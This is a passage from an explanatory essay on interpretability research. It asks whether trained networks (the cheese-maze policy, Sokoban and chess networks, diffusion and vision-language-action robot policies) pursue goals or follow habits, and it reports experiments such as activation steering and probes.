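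During this network's training, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, so going to the corner would not always have earned the reward. The mouse also had to find the cheese once it was nearby. For the test, Mini and colleagues generated 10,000 mazes with cheese anywhere. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the mouse had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. They call the square where it makes this choice the decision square.

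The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so anyone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model raised this to 82.4% using three features of the maze:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

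The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The distance to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

The last feature, straight-line distance from the decision square, should not matter if the mouse is simply weighing the effort of getting the cheese. It can't walk through walls, so only the number of steps should count. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close in the picture. The evidence is not strong, because the two distances from the decision square are closely correlated. The researchers also fitted the model to 13 networks whose training regions had different sizes. A longer straight-line distance made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese in nine networks, had no effect in three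 and made it more likely in one. The other two features had the same effect in all 13.

### The cheese channels

About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16 called channels. Each channel corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was.

To check whether these channels affect the mouse's moves, the researchers used activation injection between pairs of mazes. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels thus pass the cheese's location to later layers, but the 11% shows that they also carry other information.

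The effect looks more modest in a second measurement, averaged over all squares of 30 mazes. Inserting the channels from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26%. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the change was still 0.88%. Inserting 11 other randomly chosen channels changed them by about 0.5% or 0.6% in both cases. The averages are small partly because most squares in a maze have only one sensible way forward. Still, much of the channels' influence does not seem to depend on where the cheese is.

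### Moving the target by editing one number

Mini and colleagues also tried to redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position for a chosen square. The mouse often walked to that part of the maze, even past real cheese. This is called retargeting because it changes where the policy heads by changing only its representation of the target. It also resolves the ambiguity in the example of the red and blue bins, because the edit specified a place rather than a turn or a sequence of moves, and the rest of the network found a route there through a maze layout that was new to it.

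To measure success, they removed the cheese and multiplied the probabilities of all the moves on the shortest path to the chosen square. They then took the root that corrects for the length of the path:

$$P=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value in each.

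These scores are not success rates. If every move on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the mouse has only about a 1% chance of walking the path without deviating, although it may still arrive after some extra moves. The measure can also hide a decisive mistake. If nine of the ten moves have a probability of 0.95 but the correct turn at the one crucial junction has a probability of 0.05, the score is still 0.71, even though the mouse almost always goes the wrong way. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing one edit with another, or with no edit.

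Retargeting raised the score at every distance from the mouse's usual route, which runs from the bottom left to the top right, but it worked less well far from that route and in large mazes. When the researchers inserted channels from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. Placing real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did, so the network must also track cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues did not find.

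### Subtracting one run from another

Their other method compares the network's activations on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, so it needs no search for channels. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first and called the difference the cheese vector. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese.

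They computed the vector with the mouse at its starting square. If $h$ stands for the activations, the edited activations when the mouse is at square $s$ are

$$h'(s)=h_{\text{cheese}}(s)-\left[h_{\text{cheese}}(\text{start})-h_{\text{no cheese}}(\text{start})\right].$$

At the starting square, the subtraction leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so its effect there is guaranteed. The informative result is that it still works after the mouse has moved.

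The cheese vector seems to represent the presence of cheese at a particular place more than the mouse's desire for it. Subtracting the vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. Adding the vector did not make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly, as we would expect if it represented desire.

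Mini and colleagues made a top-right vector in a similar way, by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could get further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. When they added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both effects appeared.

### Several goals or several habits?

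Mini and colleagues interpret the network as having several goals, such as the cheese and the corner, and which one it pursues depends on the situation. But it could instead have several navigation habits, such as "approach cheese that looks near" and "otherwise go up and to the right", each triggered by what is in the picture.

The best evidence for goals is that the mouse can be retargeted to a newly marked square in an unfamiliar maze, which a stored sequence of turns could not achieve. The network must be able to represent a place and find a route to it. However, the mouse had 200 million steps of practice at reaching cheese in mazes. A well-practised habit of following corridors toward a marked place would produce the same behaviour, even if the network did not represent the cheese as something worth getting.

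Preferences can look more orderly than a collection of habits would suggest. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze networks to reach coloured shapes, such as a red cross. Most of the networks learned to reach one object and then trained again on another. The researchers then offered each network every possible pair from 24 objects, many of them new. They gave each object a score $s$ and modelled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as

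$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The networks also still favored features of the first object after training on the second.

A network could show such consistency without having goals. Brown and Young could predict the networks' choices well with a model that gives each colour and shape a value and adds an object's two values together. A network that is merely drawn to crosses and to red things would produce the same consistent ranking. Which feature matters more also varies between experiments. Shape generally mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's, but colour mattered more when Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The mouse chose the gem 89% of the time.

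Habits explain some stranger behaviour more easily. Langosco and colleagues trained another mouse to open chests, using up one key per chest. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the mouse went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it had already collected.

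A later study, *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, describes a similar case in the game Heist, where a character must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. When the researchers removed the locks, the character could have gone straight to the gem, but it still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time. The study's explanation is that activations in this layer normally rise as the character collects items, so the edit makes the game look further along than it is. On this account, the stage of the game triggers the choice of target. The result does not rule out that the keys had become goals in their own right.

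A network can form habits even when no experimenter has built a misleading cue into the game. In *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023), an agent saw a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and had to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It could remember the signal, but it soon settled on one route for each colour and could then choose the goal from its position alone. When the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed it from one route onto the other, it could no longer choose the right goal. *Breaking Habits* (2025) uses "habit" to mean a shortcut of this kind, which works only along the paths an agent usually takes.

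A better test would require the mouse to combine two things it had learned separately, as outcome devaluation does with rats. The mouse could learn to find cheese in ordinary mazes and learn, in separate mazes with no cheese, that stepping on a button opens a door to some other reward. It would then face cheese behind a closed door, with the button in the opposite direction. If it represents getting the cheese as an end, it should walk away from the cheese to the button. It should also ignore the button when the door is not in its way, since otherwise it may only have a habit of stepping on buttons. Failure would be weaker evidence than success, because a small network without memory may be unable to combine the two lessons even if it does represent getting the cheese as an end.

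An easier check, which needs no new training, would be to build pairs of mazes in which the cheese is the same number of steps away but looks near in one and far in the other. A difference in behaviour would confirm that visual closeness triggers the pursuit. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Mini and colleagues report a test with buttons or with matched mazes. Until someone runs one, the evidence supports the claim that the maze network represents a target and can often find a way to it, but not that it cares about the result of getting there.

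### What the name "goal misgeneralization" claims

The term "goal misgeneralization" comes from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They apply it when a system has the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour in a new situation fits a different goal. They state that the system need not represent that goal internally.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples shows how little the definition assumes. They gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with two unknowns, in which the model asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was before it answered. They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question, but the same behaviour could also be described as a habit of asking first.

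Langosco and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires the system to count as an agent rather than a device in the test by Orseau and colleagues. They applied this test only to artificial paths in a simple grid, not to CoinRun. The devices in the test could detect only what was on the square directly ahead. They did not include a rule like "head for the top right", which is the obvious rival explanation for the mouse's behavior.

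"Goal misgeneralization" describes the CoinRun results well, because the character kept its skills and used them to go to the wrong place. It describes the maze network's behavior less well. The mouse reached the cheese in most test mazes, and in some it went to neither the cheese nor the corner, so it had not simply replaced the right goal with a wrong one.

Explaining the agent's behavior by a goal goes beyond what the experiments tested. If the CoinRun character had the end of the level as a goal, it should have stopped there when the wall became passable, and it did not. If its goal was to move right, it should go left for a while when an obstacle leaves no other way to get further right. If it only had a habit of running right, it would stay stuck against the obstacle.

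## Do networks that play Sokoban and chess plan toward an end?

Getting past an obstacle can require moving away from the destination. A plan will produce that detour, but a simple habit of heading for the destination will not. A network has a plan if it represents a sequence of actions before taking them and changing that representation changes what it does. Players who do not look ahead do badly at both Sokoban and chess, and the networks that play these games provide the strongest evidence so far that training can produce internal structure aimed at an end.

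### An early attempt with OpenAI Five

In April 2019, a system called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. Games last about 40 minutes, and each character takes thousands of actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) asks whether a character plans to attack a tower or just does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

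Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for an answer in the system's memory, a list of numbers that it updated several times a second. They trained small extra networks, called decoders, to predict from this memory which enemy buildings the team would soon destroy. The number that a decoder had to predict at time $t$ was

$$y_t=\max(\gamma\,y_{t+1},\,x_t),$$

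where $x_t$ is 1 if the building falls on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma=1-1/900$. The number is therefore close to 1 just before a tower falls and about 0.6 a minute earlier.

The decoders could predict objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against the champions, they predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In another, the decoders stopped predicting an attack on a tower when an enemy arrived to defend it.

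However, the decoders also predicted which of the team's own buildings the enemy would destroy. OpenAI Five did not plan those attacks, so its memory must have contained forecasts, and the decoders may have predicted its own attacks from forecasts too, rather than from plans. To find out, Raiman and colleagues would have had to edit the memory and see whether the attacks changed, which they did not do.

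### Sokoban and the DRC network

Researchers have since made such edits in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The character can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In the usual training setup, the character earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

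The network in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each with 32 channels that correspond to maps of the board. Unlike the maze network, it has a memory, because it carries activations from one step to the next. Before each move, it runs through its layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

Training is model-free, which means that nobody gives the network the rules of the game or a simulator for trying out moves. Training can still produce a network that predicts the consequences of a push internally, if doing so earns more reward. So a DRC need not be a collection of habits like the model-free learner that Carvalho and colleagues describe.

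### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues used probes to look for such predictions. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the character would push a box off that square later in the level, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the character would step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe's possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

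Each probe received only the 32 activations that one layer holds for that square. If $g$ stands for these activations, the probe gives each answer $k$ the score

$$l_k = w_k\cdot g,$$

where $w_k$ is a list of 32 numbers that the probe has learned. Five answers with 32 numbers each make 160 parameters, which is far too few to solve a Sokoban level. The probes nevertheless predicted the character's later behaviour well, and much better than similar probes that received the picture of the board. When the researchers drew the answers as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

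The plans improved when the network had more time. Bush and colleagues gave the network 15 extra ticks by making the character stand still for its first five steps. The probes' predictions became more accurate over those ticks. In some levels, the arrows first showed a direct route that was blocked, then changed to a longer route that worked.

To find out whether the network uses these plans, the researchers edited them. Adding $w_k$ to the activations at a square raises the score of answer $k$ there, since

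$$w_k\cdot(g+w_k)=w_k\cdot g+\lVert w_k\rVert^2 .$$

They built 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. Without any edit, the character took the short route. They then added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the character solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the experiment with vectors from probes that had random weights.

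| Edited plan | Vectors from | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character's path | Trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Character's path | Random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | Trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | Random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' success rates varied greatly between sets. The vectors may have sometimes worked because disrupting the short route in these levels leaves only the long one. But the trained vectors did far better, so the network's choice of route depends on the plan that the probes detect.

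These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on difficult standard levels, changing the plan at a single square. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted success as being able to turn the box in any of the three other directions without getting it stuck. Editing the character's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count. The plan for the boxes thus seems to matter most, and the character's steps largely follow from it.

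When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. A network that only replayed a stored sequence of moves would not recover in this way.

They also explained why the character sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with each step. When they made it stand still for the first six steps, about 75% of the early circling disappeared. The plan also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments. Circling evidently gives the network time to compute before it makes a push that it can't undo. The network need not intend to gain time, since training would reinforce circling if it led to more solved levels.

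### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure that produces these plans. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, which they call path channels, hold parts of the plan directly. In a path channel for "right", a high value on a square means a box on that square will go right.

In a corridor with the character on square 0, a box on square 1 and a target on square 5, the character has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The finished plan therefore consists of high values on those four squares in a "right" channel. The network first detects the box and the target and activates the channel on squares 1 and 4. Learned weights, called plan extension kernels, then spread the activation forward from the box to square 2 and backward from the target to square 3, where the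 two halves meet and complete the plan.

Other weights let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative values. The weights that extend a path also spread these values back along it, which erases a path that leads to a dead end. When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. Some channels hold moves more than about ten steps away, so the network can plan to push one box rightward across a square and later push another downward across it.

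In one large level, a path growing backward from the target passed a turning and hit a wall, then turned and hit another wall. Negative values erased this branch, and the path grew through the turning it had passed and connected to the box. When the researchers made the negative values positive, the planned path went through the wall.

They also tested whether the network needs the information stored in the path channels. At each step, they erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channels from the current picture. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels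 and kernels.

The procedure usually finds short routes, which fits a reward that penalizes every step. But Taufeeque and colleagues showed that the network does not compare the lengths of routes. They started it with two unfinished paths to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first. The step penalty therefore shaped the network, but its plans do not aim to minimize steps.

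Based on these results, the researchers call the DRC a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing the values of several complete plans, because they could not find any such values. The 2025 study suggests that the activations in the path channels serve as these values, since they strengthen promising paths and weaken blocked ones. Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained. For example, moving the character by one square can change which plan the network chooses.

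### From a 10×10 board to a 40×40 board

A good test of this account is whether researchers can use it to fix a failure. The network trained only on 10×10 boards, including the outer walls. Its final part, which turns the plan into a move, accepts only boards of that size, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the channels. The rest of the network could then play on larger boards, but it failed on a 40×40 level because the activations in the path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares.

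The remedy was to multiply by a constant the weights that maintain and extend the plan. Suppose a path keeps 80% of its strength with each new square. After 15 squares, it has $0.8^{15}\approx0.04$ of its original strength. If the weights are 1.2 times as large, the path keeps 96% with each square and has $0.96^{15}\approx0.54$ of its original strength after 15. If they are 1.4 times as large, each square multiplies the strength by 1.12, so the path gets stronger as it gets longer.

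Taufeeque and colleagues give the factor as 1.4 in their summary, but in their detailed account a factor of 1.2 solved the 40×40 level. At 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and could no longer backtrack. The network needed no further training in either case. This is strong evidence that it has learned a general way of building paths, since it could not have stored a route for a board sixteen times the size of any in its training.

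### Look-ahead in chess

Chess, unlike Sokoban, has an opponent. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network can also play without the search, choosing each move after processing the position once, and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. Pattern recognition was a plausible explanation for this strength.

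Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a chess network looks ahead, using about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it does not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it. After the pawn takes the knight, White checkmates with a rook. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that chooses it may already represent the rook move.

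A probe trained on the network's activations predicted this third move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

The researchers then checked whether the information affects the choice of the first move. Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. One square at a time, they copied in activations from a slightly different position and measured how much this reduced the log-odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability. Changing the activations in a middle layer for the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the square where the two positions differed, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect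 of only 0.55.

The network also has a component that passes information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Blocking this one connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking the component's other 4,095 connections all at once had much less effect.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe could still find the seventh move's destination more often than on a random network, but its accuracy was low. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two lines of play that the network rated about equally. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if the network compares the two lines.

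Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose difficult puzzles that the network solves, so these experiments do not show that it looks ahead in most positions. Cruz also acknowledges that the results cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned to link a knight sacrifice on one square with a checkmate on another, and might activate both together. Some of its components respond to particular patterns of captures, or mainly to positions that lead to checkmate. But one of them handles the fifth move in much the same way as the third, which suggests something more general than a list of memorised combinations.

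### Winning moves that the network discards

Even when the network computes a winning line, it may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an inner layer ranked the winning move first but the full network chose a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. Most of the winning moves begin a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

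Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and disturbing the third move's square still lowered the probability of the winning move. The failure occurred in later layers, mostly the last one.

Leela's network also has a value head, an output that estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network chose. The network therefore does not reliably choose the move with the best expected outcome, even though it can estimate outcomes well. However, the network chooses its move in a single run on the original position, and the researchers obtained the estimates by running it again on each new position, so the result does not show that it rated the winning move higher and rejected it anyway.

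Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the winning moves. To test this, they steered the network in its fourteenth layer, the second-to-last, so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then found the winning move in 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before steering and failed 129 that it had solved. Random edits of the same size helped much less.

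This resembles, but does not exactly match, the silencing test that Schulz and Scheuber proposed for habits. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles in which no layer had originally found the winning move, so steering did more than recover solutions already present in the network. Steering may have made the network choose aggressive moves more often, and these are often right in puzzles.

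The training objective does not explain the failures either. Leela's network learns to predict how much weight a search would give each move, and when the researchers ran that search on these puzzles, it put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. Safe moves are usually good in ordinary games, and the network seems to have learned to prefer them even in positions where they are wrong. A network can therefore contain a working procedure for finding good moves without that procedure determining which move it plays.

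### Planning and having a portable goal

A system can also plan well without having a goal that can guide its behaviour in new circumstances, or being able to take on a different goal. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) point out in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* that the chess program Stockfish, which plans extremely well, cannot play a variant called Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture every white piece. Stockfish's search aims at checkmate, and the researchers had to use another program that supports Horde.

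The DRC's end is similarly fixed, because its learned weights start paths at squares that look like targets. This end carries over fairly well between Sokoban levels, which each place the boxes, targets and walls differently, and to some larger boards with more boxes. Bush and colleagues also show examples in which the network's plan adapts when walls appear or disappear during a level. On the tests used for the soup arm, the DRC copes with moved objects and often with a blocked path. There is stronger evidence that it has a goal than that the maze mouse does, since researchers have traced how the DRC builds a route to a target and abandons one that fails.

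But the successful edits changed only the character's routes. In the experiments by Bush and colleagues, a trial counted only if the character solved the level, so the end was the same with and without the edit. The closest attempt to change the end was a 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained a probe to read which target the network would fill next and then edited the network's activations to select another. This worked in 4.6% of cases on average and 13.2% at best. The probe was not very accurate, so the edit may have missed the activations that matter. Even if it had worked every time, it would have changed only the order in which the character filled the targets.

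None of these studies gave a Sokoban or chess network a new end by editing its activations. Mini and colleagues came closer with the maze mouse, which they could often send to a new square by changing one number. In a similar experiment on the DRC, researchers would move the activations that mark a real target to an empty floor square. Given how the network builds paths, it might well push a box there. That would move the target, but the network's end would still be to put boxes on marked squares. Getting it to keep boxes away from targets would be a bigger change.

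Mészáros and colleagues also tested for a new end by changing the rules of the game. They trained a network to imitate Stockfish's moves in ordinary chess, then had it play Horde, a variant in which Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network receives only the current position, so its input doesn't indicate that Black has this new goal. Good play as Black would be hard to interpret, since capturing pieces is also useful in ordinary chess.

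Their other tests kept the end the same but used less familiar positions. In puzzles with an extra queen or another combination of pieces that never occurred in training, the network chose Stockfish's top move 67.7% of the time, almost as often as in familiar puzzles (70.5%). On boards where White had up to 15 knights and several rooks against a lone king, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best. Many moves may win in such positions, so a move outside the top ten isn't necessarily bad. Still, the network mostly followed the rules while losing much of its ability to choose good moves. A network could fail this way because it had checkmate as its goal but lacked the skill to reach it, or because it had only learned which moves suit familiar positions.

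Outcome devaluation would be a more informative test, and Sokoban suits it well. After normal training, the network could train separately on levels where every box starts on a target and the character earns points for pushing boxes off. These levels would never require it to push a box onto a target. The network would then return to the ordinary levels, with no rewards and no further learning. If it represents boxes on targets as an outcome worth reaching, it should now stop putting them there. If its paths start wherever it detects a target, it should keep solving the puzzles.

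## Does a robot policy represent its task or replay a movement?

Networks that play Sokoban or chess do badly unless they look ahead, so training pushes them toward some form of planning. A robot policy trained by imitation can succeed by storing the demonstrated movements, so its training does not push it toward planning.

### Looking up the nearest demonstration

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that diffusion policies, a popular kind of robot policy, work in this way. Like the flow-matching policies described earlier, a diffusion policy starts from random noise, which it removes in steps to leave a sequence of commands. These policies typically have over 100 million parameters but learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. Engineers also train them well past the point where their predictions for held-out demonstrations start to get worse. This is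 a mistake in most of machine learning, but diffusion policies seem to need it. He, Liu and colleagues argue that this is because the network memorises the demonstrations. At run time, it in effect finds the training image most like the current one and recalls the movement that went with it.

To test this, they trained an arm to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They then put the cup between these places, moved it through an area that the demonstrations had left out, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. They also added objects such as a hammer, and in some trials replaced the fixed camera's picture with a photo of a cat or a dog. For each movement, they calculated the similarity score

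$$S=1-\frac{d(\text{movement},\ \text{closest demonstration})}{d(\text{closest demonstration},\ \text{second-closest})},$$

where $d$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If the two demonstrations run 4 centimetres apart and the arm moves midway between them, $S$ is 0.5. If the arm stays within 2 millimetres of one of them, $S$ is at least 0.95.

The scores were close to 1 even in unfamiliar scenes. When the cup stood between several positions used in training, the arm closely followed one of the nearest demonstrations instead of taking a path in between. When the camera image showed a cat or a dog, the arm still carried out a demonstrated movement. In unfamiliar scenes, it tended to repeat the same one or two demonstrations.

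The trials with animal photos reveal little about goals because the photos hid the cup from the fixed camera. Even a policy that represented the cup as its target would have had to guess where it was. The trials with the cup between training positions are better evidence, since the cup was in plain view and a policy that pursued it should have moved to it.

He et al. also built an explicit lookup table. A small network turns each training image into a short list of numbers, which is stored with the corresponding movement. At run time, the network converts the current image in the same way, and the program plays the movement stored with the most similar list. If no stored list is similar enough, the program flags the scene as unfamiliar.

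| | Diffusion policy | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Successful grasps with the cup in a training place | 100% | 100% |
| Time to choose a movement | about 2.65 seconds | about 0.009 seconds |
| Size | 5.3 GB | 45.5 MB |
| Right demonstration chosen in seven altered scenes | 5 | 5, with the other two flagged |

The lookup table is about 300 times faster than the diffusion policy and uses less than a hundredth of the memory. Its success shows that lookup is enough for this task, but the diffusion policy could produce the same grasps in a different way, just as the two tic-tac-toe programs played identical games using different procedures. The similarity scores are better evidence that the diffusion policy itself recalls stored movements.

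Both systems process new images after each stretch of movement and select the next movement, so they can respond to changes. In the terms used earlier, this is a habit triggered by the scene rather than a single fixed movement.

Memorisation may also result from having so few demonstrations. He and colleagues trained small networks to generate points on the outline of a star. A network with 9.5 million parameters trained on 20 points mostly reproduced those 20. When trained on 100,000 points, the same kind of network traced the whole outline. On an ellipse, even networks trained on few points filled in stretches where the training points lay close together. He and colleagues therefore expect diffusion policies to generalise better with enough data, though they think robotics does not have enough yet. They tested diffusion policies only on small datasets.

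### Injecting one task into another

VLAs learn from far more data than a cup-grasping arm's policy, so they might represent their tasks even if small diffusion policies do not. Grant and colleagues tested five VLAs, including π0.5, with activation injection, mostly in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks.

1. The policy carries out task A. At every step, the experimenters record the activations in layers 16 and 17 of its action expert. The expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so these are the last two.
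2. The policy starts task B, with B's instruction and B's scene in front of its cameras.
3. At every step, the experimenters overwrite the activations in those two layers with the ones they recorded during A.
4. They compare the resulting commands with those from ordinary runs of A and B.

If the injected activations represent a task like "pick up the cup", the policy should find the cup in B's scene. If they represent a movement, the arm should repeat A's path regardless of the scene.

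The comparison uses the cosine between two lists of commands, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. At step $t$, the injected run produces commands $a_t$, and

$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t,a_t^A)-\cos(a_t,a_t^B).$$

Suppose A's command is to move right, B's is to move forward, and the injected arm moves 0.9 to the right and 0.1 forward. The cosine is 0.99 with A's command and 0.11 with B's, so $\Delta_t$ is 0.88 and the arm is following A. Grant and colleagues treat values between −0.05 and 0.05 as ties. Their main override rate is the share of the remaining cases in which the arm follows A. They also report a rate over all cases, which counts the arm as following A whenever $\Delta_t$ is above zero.

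| Policy | Runs | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties | Runs completing task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The ties matter most for X-VLA, a model with about a billion parameters, because they make up 60% of its cases, and its 99.8% rate covers only the other 40%. The rate with ties is 52.8% when measured from the gripper's velocity instead of the commands. In a tied case, X-VLA may have stalled or gone somewhere unrelated to either task. A tie does not mean that it was successfully doing task B, which it never completed in these runs.

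For GR00T N1.5, a model for humanoid robots, the result was 57.0% when measured from commands and 6.7% when measured from gripper velocity. Ties are not the main reason for this drop, since only 5.6% of the velocity cases were ties. The result therefore depends heavily on what the experimenters measure. It also varied across sets of tasks, from 33.3% to 85.6% by the original measure.

SmolVLA's 52.1% averages two interventions. Injecting into its action expert gave 78.6%, while injecting into its vision-language part gave 25.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute its resistance to the way its two parts alternate. But the injection was also weaker in this model, because it replaced only what one component of each layer adds to the activations and left the rest of B's activations in place.

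A high override rate also does not mean that the arm reproduced task A exactly. In a separate set of 35 fully injected runs on π0.5, the arm's commands had an average cosine of 0.55 with A's and 0.15 with B's, so they were closer to A's but not very close. When Grant and colleagues compared whole paths, 87.0% of 338 runs were closer to A's path, but for long tasks only 45.8% were.

To check whether the effect came only from disrupting the policy, they injected random activations of the same size. The arm then followed A in 45.5% of 200 runs, about the rate expected by chance. The random activations disrupted the policy, since the arm usually failed at B, but they did not redirect it toward A. The redirection therefore depends on the specific content of A's activations. The control does not show whether that content represents a movement or a goal.

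The simulated runs also make it hard to tell whether the policy represents its task or replays a movement. Of the 1,968 runs on π0.5, 1,614 came from a set of ten tasks that share one scene, so the objects for task A were present during task B, in roughly their usual places. An arm that repeats A's path would go to the same spot as an arm that pursues A's object, as in the example of the red and blue bins before the experimenter swaps them.

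### The same injection on a physical arm

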